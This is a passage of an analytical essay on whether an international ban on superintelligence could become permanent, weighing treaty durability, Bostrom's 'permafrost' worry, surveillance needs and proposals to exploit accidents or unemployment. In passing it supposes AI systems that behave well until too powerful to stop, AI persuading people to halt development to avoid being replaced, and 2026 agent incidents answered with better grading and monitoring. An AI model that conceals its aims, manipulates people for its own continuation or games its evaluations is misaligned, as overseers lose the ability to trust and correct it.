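| What a country gives up when it leaves | Its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |

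The second row matters most. The draft's executive council can lift the ban only by unanimous agreement, so either the United States or China could keep it in force worldwide. Either might do so if it expected the other to win a new race.

Suppose AI has become safe, the council votes every three years on lifting the ban, and each member has a 70% chance of agreeing. If the council has two members and both must agree, there is a 49% chance that they lift the ban at the first vote and an 87% chance that they have lifted it after three. With five members, those chances fall to 17% and 42%. These figures assume that members reconsider each time. A government that benefits from the ban would probably vote the same way every time, in which case holding more votes would not help.

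Finke's version has the opposite weakness, because a government that wants to build superintelligence can wait five years, reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be long enough. One compromise, which Finke mentions as a variation, is to let a chosen group of members approve the exit conditions, so that no single country outside the group could block them.

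### How a pause could become permanent

The simplest way for a temporary ban to become permanent is for governments to do nothing. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium would continue until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Ball observed in the debate that the American system makes new laws hard to pass. This helps prevent a hasty ban, but it would also make a ban hard to repeal once passed.

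Governments might also add conditions for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power, international instability and misuse before lifting the halt. If each of two independent conditions has an 80% chance of being met within thirty years, the chance of meeting both is 64%. With six such conditions, the chance of meeting all of them is 26%.

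A ban can become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasts, because unused computing power builds up. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the sixteenfold jump after two years would become a thousandfold jump after five. A cautious government would have a stronger reason to extend the ban each time it came up for renewal.

There would also be strong pressure against keeping the ban. Better algorithms would make it harder to enforce, and any government that feared a secret foreign project would be tempted to start its own. Three of the agreements in Finke's survey required rival great powers to hold back weapons they valued highly: the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. All have ended, each after roughly 15 to 30 years. The surviving treaties mostly required less of the great powers or, like the Biological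 Weapons Convention, had a great power that cheated.

A treaty with a 5% chance of ending each year would last 20 years on average, which is about how long these treaties lasted. Its chance of lasting a century would be 0.6%. That would rise to 5% if the yearly chance of ending were 3%, and to 37% if it were 1%.

This is a very small sample, and a ban could last more than a century and still end. But it suggests that a conditional prohibition like the draft treaty is more likely to collapse before AI is safe than to become permanent. The chance that it becomes permanent is probably a few per cent at most. It could easily last ten or twenty years longer than necessary, though, because a few governments could stop it from being lifted and experts would disagree about the danger.

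The risk that a temporary ban outlasts the danger would be considerably higher if governments made the ban much harder to break, for example with switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips. These switches would deter a country from leaving the ban to build something dangerous, but they would equally deter one that wanted to leave because the danger had passed.

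## Would never building superintelligence be a catastrophe?

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in the early 2000s and never limited it to extinction. In a 2013 paper he listed four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity could die out. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the point at which people have nearly all the technology that is physically possible. It could reach maturity in a badly flawed form, such as a permanent tyranny. Or it could reach maturity in good shape and later ruin its prospects. Bostrom calls the second kind "permanent stagnation", and a permanent ban on superintelligence might cause it.

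In a November 2023 interview with Florence Read for the British website UnHerd, Bostrom said an existential catastrophe needs "some sort of indefinite longevity". Civilisations have collapsed before, he said, and others have risen after them. One of his examples of an existential catastrophe was a surveillance state so strong that nobody could ever overthrow it.

This definition can produce an odd ranking. A commenter on *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the interview, points out that a plague that killed 99% of people might not qualify, because the survivors could recover. A permanent ban could qualify even if it killed no one.

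### The permafrost

Most of the UnHerd interview was about the dangers of AI. Towards the end, Bostrom said that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he thinks every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence. He had begun to worry that fear of AI might overshoot and lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He told Read that this "still seems unlikely, but less unlikely than it did a year ago".

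He had a stigma in mind more than a treaty. He said that people move in herds, and that AI might get such a bad reputation that nobody could say anything good about it. In a fuller transcript that Mowshowitz quotes, Bostrom adds that governments could use existing AI for surveillance, propaganda and censorship, and that whatever people happened to believe in five or ten years might then become fixed. A ban on superintelligence that still allowed today's AI would not remove those tools.

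Bostrom based the warning on how quickly opinion had changed in the previous year. He said that if attitudes kept changing at that speed for several more years, the result would be more or less a permanent ban. Three years later the public is uneasy, but no major government supports a ban.

Some commentators thought the interview showed that Bostrom had changed his mind. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called it an "about-face". But Bostrom also said that people should worry slightly *more* about AI than they did, though no more than that. When Read asked whether he regretted concentrating on risk, he said yes, then explained that for decades about 10,000 people had been building AI while perhaps five thought about how to control it. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the regret with this explanation, as many readers will.

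The Daily Beast goes further than Bostrom and considers stagnation a greater danger than hostile AI. It argues that fear of nuclear power and genetic engineering has done real harm, whereas the risks of superintelligence are "purely theoretical and fictional". That harm was real but not existential. Countries that gave up nuclear power can build reactors again, and many others never gave it up.

In a later interview with GULAN Media (2026), Bostrom mentioned in passing that concern for the welfare of digital minds might contribute to a backlash that could "slow or halt" AI. In his 2026 paper on timing, he thought an international prohibition was the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He has not given a numerical estimate of the danger in any of these sources.

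### How much would humanity lose?

Advocates of a ban largely agree with Bostrom that never building superintelligence would be terrible, but they disagree with him about how it compares with extinction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2022 that its leaders thought never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history" and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. Mowshowitz quotes this and says he cannot think of anyone who explicitly denies that it would be tragic.

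A simple calculation makes the comparison clearer. Suppose people had to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. Let s be the share of humanity's potential that people could achieve without it, and x the chance that building it kills everyone. Building it achieves 1 − x of that potential on average, and never building it achieves s. The gamble is therefore better if

x < 1 − s.

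| Share of potential achievable without superintelligence | Highest extinction risk worth taking to avoid "never" |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% |

An existential catastrophe destroys *most* of humanity's potential, so s must be below one half for a permanent ban to count as one. On this reckoning, a ban is an existential catastrophe only for someone who would accept a more than 50% chance of extinction to avoid it. Many people who use the term may not realise that it commits them to this.

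Mowshowitz would not go that far. If forced to choose, he would accept some risk of extinction to avoid a world that never builds AGI. He puts his limit above 2% but far below 50%, and thinks the actual risk is well over that limit. This implies either that he thinks people could achieve more than half of their potential without superintelligence or that he is cautious about gambling with everyone's lives. If MIRI's leaders meant "nearly all" literally, they should accept a much higher risk than he does. They can still consistently oppose building superintelligence, because they think extinction is almost certain with present methods and they want a ban that could end.

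In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) takes the opposite view, calling never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". Wolajacy argues that this may be the best chance anyone will get to build it, because AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment. A pause, on this view, would scare investors away and leave progress dependent on the slow improvement of chips.

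That is a reason to expect a long delay, but not to conclude that superintelligence would never arrive. If chips kept improving at the pace described earlier, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in twenty-five years, and a university might be able to afford it. Investors have abandoned AI before, in the 1970s and around 1990, and they came back.

It is very hard to say what s is. People might cure most diseases and settle other planets without superintelligence, only more slowly. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that the nearby galaxies could support about a quadrillion times as many lives lived in computer simulations as biological ones. A world without superintelligence might keep most of its potential if only biological lives count, but it would lose nearly all of it if simulated lives count equally, because a ban that strictly limited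 computing power would rule out such simulations.

So two people could agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether a permanent ban would be a catastrophe. Successfully building superintelligence would not guarantee the best outcome either. Bostrom himself warned Read of a future in which most minds are digital and people horribly oppress them.

### Would something else destroy us first?

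Bostrom also argues that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. He imagines humanity developing advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and finally superintelligence. Each might kill everyone, so people would have to survive three risks in a row. He thinks that if superintelligence came first and went well, it would deal with the other two.

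The order matters only if the other risks are large. AI Impacts notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century. Suppose building superintelligence today carries a 10% risk but, if it succeeds, removes the danger of pandemics. Waiting a century still gives humanity a better chance of survival if the delay lowers the AI risk below about 7% (29/30 × 0.93 ≈ 0.90). A hundred years of safety research could plausibly do that. Bostrom accepts that people need time to prepare for AI, but he doesn't say how much.

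Other writers are far gloomier about a future without AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2022 that people must either make AGI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit", though Ord puts the risk from asteroids at only about one in a million per century. Scott Alexander gave at least a 50% chance that within a hundred years without AI we would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He was thinking of engineered diseases, economic stagnation, falling birth rates and the spread of authoritarian rule. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, and still thought short, well-designed pauses could help.

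Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts comparison of past restrictions, thinks none of Alexander's dangers comes close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia. He expects the median person to be much richer in a century even without AGI. Alexander's figure also combines extinction with decline, even though countries have recovered from economic collapse and dictatorship.

But even a small risk accumulates. At one in 30 per century, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving one century, 71% of surviving ten and 3% of surviving a hundred. This partly supports Bostrom's remark that civilisation is unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years while it waits, though a 71% chance is better than he suggests. The calculation assumes that people never improve their defences. Another commenter on *Bostrom Goes Unheard* suggests self-sufficient colonies away from Earth, which would protect humanity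 from a pandemic without superintelligence. Mowshowitz adds that current AI makes these other dangers worse, and expects that to continue roughly until AGI arrives.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Critics also fear what governments would have to do to enforce a ban. In the 2023 forum debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose warned that a global government able to enforce an indefinite ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought an indefinite pause would eventually fail without a worldwide police state. As AI Impacts summarises this common worry, researchers could move to countries with weaker rules, and better algorithms might one day let somebody build AGI on a personal computer. To prevent that, governments would have to watch everyone's computers.

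Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* sets out a dozen possible futures, including some in which superintelligence is never built. In one, called "1984" after George Orwell's novel, a human-run surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently prevents superintelligence. In another, people give up advanced technology and return to a simpler life. Tegmark has since become one of the best-known campaigners for a prohibition, so he evidently thinks a ban need not lead to either outcome.

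Bostrom has examined how far such surveillance might have to go. The Daily Beast presents his 2019 idea of a "freedom tag", a necklace covered in cameras, as a way to prevent dangerous AI. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the paper where the idea appears, is about dangerous inventions in general. In it, Bostrom considers what a society could do if some discovery allowed almost anyone to cause mass destruction, for example by making a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. Milder measures might well fail then, but AI is not in that situation while training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

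One H100 chip running at half its full speed would need about 6,300 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues' historical trend suggests, then after eight years the same chip could take one year to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept something very close to this. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on their book's website, they concede that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. They want governments to stop that progress now, so that enforcement never has to reach people's homes. They compare a ban with the control of nuclear weapons and say that banning one more technology "isn't going to plunge the world into totalitarianism". They add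 that their ban would bar governments from building superintelligence too.

The nuclear comparison works well for large data centres, which are expensive, conspicuous and few, but less well for algorithms, because stopping their improvement means controlling what scientists study and publish. A government that watched several thousand AI researchers would still be very far from watching everybody. The answer therefore depends on whether algorithms keep improving under a ban. Heninger expects progress to slow dramatically as money and talent go elsewhere. If the computation needed fell to a third of its previous level every ten years instead of every year, the eight years in the example would become eighty.

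Heninger mainly replies that a sweeping ban can happen without a dramatic cause. He says that someone told in 1978 that America would build almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian dictatorship. Instead, regulators made reactors too expensive, and the rest of society carried on. Heninger thinks people who expect dystopia from a halt to AI are making the same mistake.

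But American utilities did not have to stop anyone in the world from secretly building a reactor. Barnett concedes that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for fifty years, and Heninger acknowledges that most of his evidence covers about that length of time. They disagree about holding it back for a thousand years. Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than normal laws, because both depend on persuading each new generation to maintain them. Force alone would not preserve a police state if even its ruling elite stopped believing in it.

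Heninger's account of how a ban could stay tolerable is a good answer to Barnett, but it is awkward for anybody worried about Bostrom's permafrost. If bans last because people believe in them, a deep and lasting fear of AI could keep one in force for centuries, or even permanently, without any secret police.

Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract and included too little about how real systems behave. The incidents of 2026 partly address that complaint because they are evidence that real systems misbehave, though they are still not evidence that a catastrophe is imminent.

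### A ban as a way to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne put a lasting ban on the list of good outcomes. In *AI Survival Stories*, they start from a two-step argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of the steps fails, and the philosophers describe four ways that could happen:

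- the science proves too hard, and nobody can build such systems
- humanity bans the research, which they call a "cultural plateau"
- powerful systems exist but have goals that do not lead them to destroy us
- powerful systems with dangerous goals exist, but people reliably detect them and switch them off

Each of the four is a layer of protection, and humanity dies only if all of them fail. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of failing when the ones before it have failed. The risk is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. With no chance of a ban, only three layers would remain and the risk would be 12.5%, so even a 50% chance of a ban would halve the risk.

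In this calculation, a permanent ban counts as a complete success. The philosophers look a few thousand years ahead and define failure as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of humanity's ability to make meaningful choices. Bostrom might call a peaceful world that never built superintelligence an existential catastrophe, because he measures it against what people could have achieved.

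Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that such a ban would be difficult. It would have to be stable to protect people for thousands of years. Governments might permit today's AI and ban anything stronger, but the boundary would be fuzzy. They might ban machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. These broader bans would be easier to define but would do far more harm. A society without programming would lose much of modern medicine, communication and science, so the firmest ban would also be the most likely to cause permanent stagnation.

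The philosophers describe three ways in which humanity might come to agree on a ban. People might reflect on the danger and reject AI on moral grounds, much as they came to reject slavery. AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps to avoid being replaced by more advanced systems. Or accidents might frighten everyone into a ban. In a darker version of the first route, powerful people ban AI to "entrench their own authority", and the ban would come with the tyranny that Belrose fears.

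### Should anyone welcome an accident?

A medium-sized accident has the best chance of leading to a ban, provided that AI clearly caused it and developers could not have prevented it with a small adjustment. Small accidents are likely but seldom change many minds. Enormous ones would, but they are unlikely and might leave nobody to pass a law. The philosophers add that a near miss might be enough, and that campaigners could fake an accident.

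The incidents of 2026 met some of these conditions. AI agents clearly caused the incidents, and legislators proposed bans in September, after most of them had happened. But the harm was small, and OpenAI could say that it had improved its grading and monitoring. As long as a company can offer a plausible fix, most people will prefer it to a ban.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that if a ban is the best hope of survival, safety work that prevents small accidents might increase the danger, because the public would never see a warning. They suggest that it may be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

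In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper from the University of Oslo, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that this is morally permissible. It would make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might be unnecessary. It could also fail to achieve its aim, since a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

Governments often pass safety laws after a disaster, and few people think it wrong to argue for them then. That is very different from allowing a disaster, as an engineer would by leaving a known fault in place so that people die and others learn from it. Faking an accident would be a fraud on the public, and its discovery would probably discredit later warnings.

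Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. If AI quickly put many people out of work, unions and worried business owners in many countries might together demand a ban on more advanced systems. A company could hardly dismiss millions of lost jobs as a glitch, as it can with an accident. The job losses would have to be sudden, because workers who lost their jobs gradually might blame themselves or find new ones.

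For this reason, they suggest that people who fear extinction might at first support faster automation and oppose measures that would slow it or soften its effects, such as job protection and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. Some members of the safety movement would hasten the job losses while others organised the workers who lost their jobs. The authors wonder whether the movement could do this without the plan becoming public and defeating itself, a risk that publishing it in a journal increases.

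They call the strategy "ethically dubious", but less so than exploiting accidents. They argue that it is usually acceptable for firms to replace workers with machines because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defence fits their plan badly, because a firm automates to cut costs and the harm to its workers is a side effect, whereas their plan intends the harm and depends on withholding help that would reduce it. The people harmed would also not have agreed to this.

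The plan could make a ban more dangerous too. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that mass unemployment might produce an authoritarian backlash, raise the risk of war and leave skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. A ban that workers won to protect their jobs might also outlast the danger of extinction. They hope unions would let alignment research continue, but acknowledge that this research might acquire the same stigma as the rest of AI.

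They also answer the objection that the backlash they expect would come too late. They argue that AI companies need products that make money, so widespread automation should come before models that threaten humanity. This assumes that investors won't fund new models until they see profits, but investors have already paid for several generations of models on the promise of future profits.

### A century or never?

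The argument that a ban would be an existential catastrophe depends mostly on the ban being permanent. This table compares a century-long worldwide ban with a permanent one, using Ord's estimate for pandemics and assuming that humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years.

| | A ban of 100 years | A ban that never ends |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Nearly all die before superintelligence arrives | All die without it |
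| Humanity's long-term potential | Loses one ten-millionth, if humanity survives | Loses whatever people cannot achieve without superintelligence |
| Risk of a fatal pandemic during the ban | About 3% | Approaches certainty unless defences improve |
| Chance to correct a mistaken ban | Later generations can lift it | None |

For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, a century's delay is completely different from a permanent ban. The delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk from superintelligence by a little more than three percentage points, and most of that reduction would offset the added danger of pandemics. The two are almost the same for someone who counts only people alive today, because hardly any of them would survive the century. That is why Bostrom's 2026 calculations count even a few decades of delay as a serious loss, while his warning about a permafrost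 applies only to a permanent ban.

Mowshowitz put the chance of never building superintelligence at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not too hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades. He suspects that Bostrom, as a philosopher, thinks too readily in terms of permanent states, and he doubts that any choice fixes the distant future so firmly. Bensinger thinks an overreaction is possible but much less likely than doing too little. He still expects an overreaction in most realistic futures where humanity survives, because governments rarely get such things exactly right. He would consider a world that took far too long to build AGI a disappointment, but not a catastrophe.

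One historical warning about long abandonment comes from Ming China, which in the early 1400s stopped sending out the treasure fleets that had sailed as far as Africa. AI Impacts estimates that the decision delayed colonialism worldwide by about fifty years and may have affected China's development for centuries. Other countries could still explore the oceans because China's decision did not bind them. A successful global ban on AI would bind every country, so the countries under it would have to end it themselves.

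Few people who want a ban want it to be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody should build superintelligence "at least in anything like today's world". Sterri and Skjelbred write that reliable alignment and control would be "much more desirable than a blanket ban". Even the open-ended ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would bind only the United States, so it could not stop humanity from ever building superintelligence.
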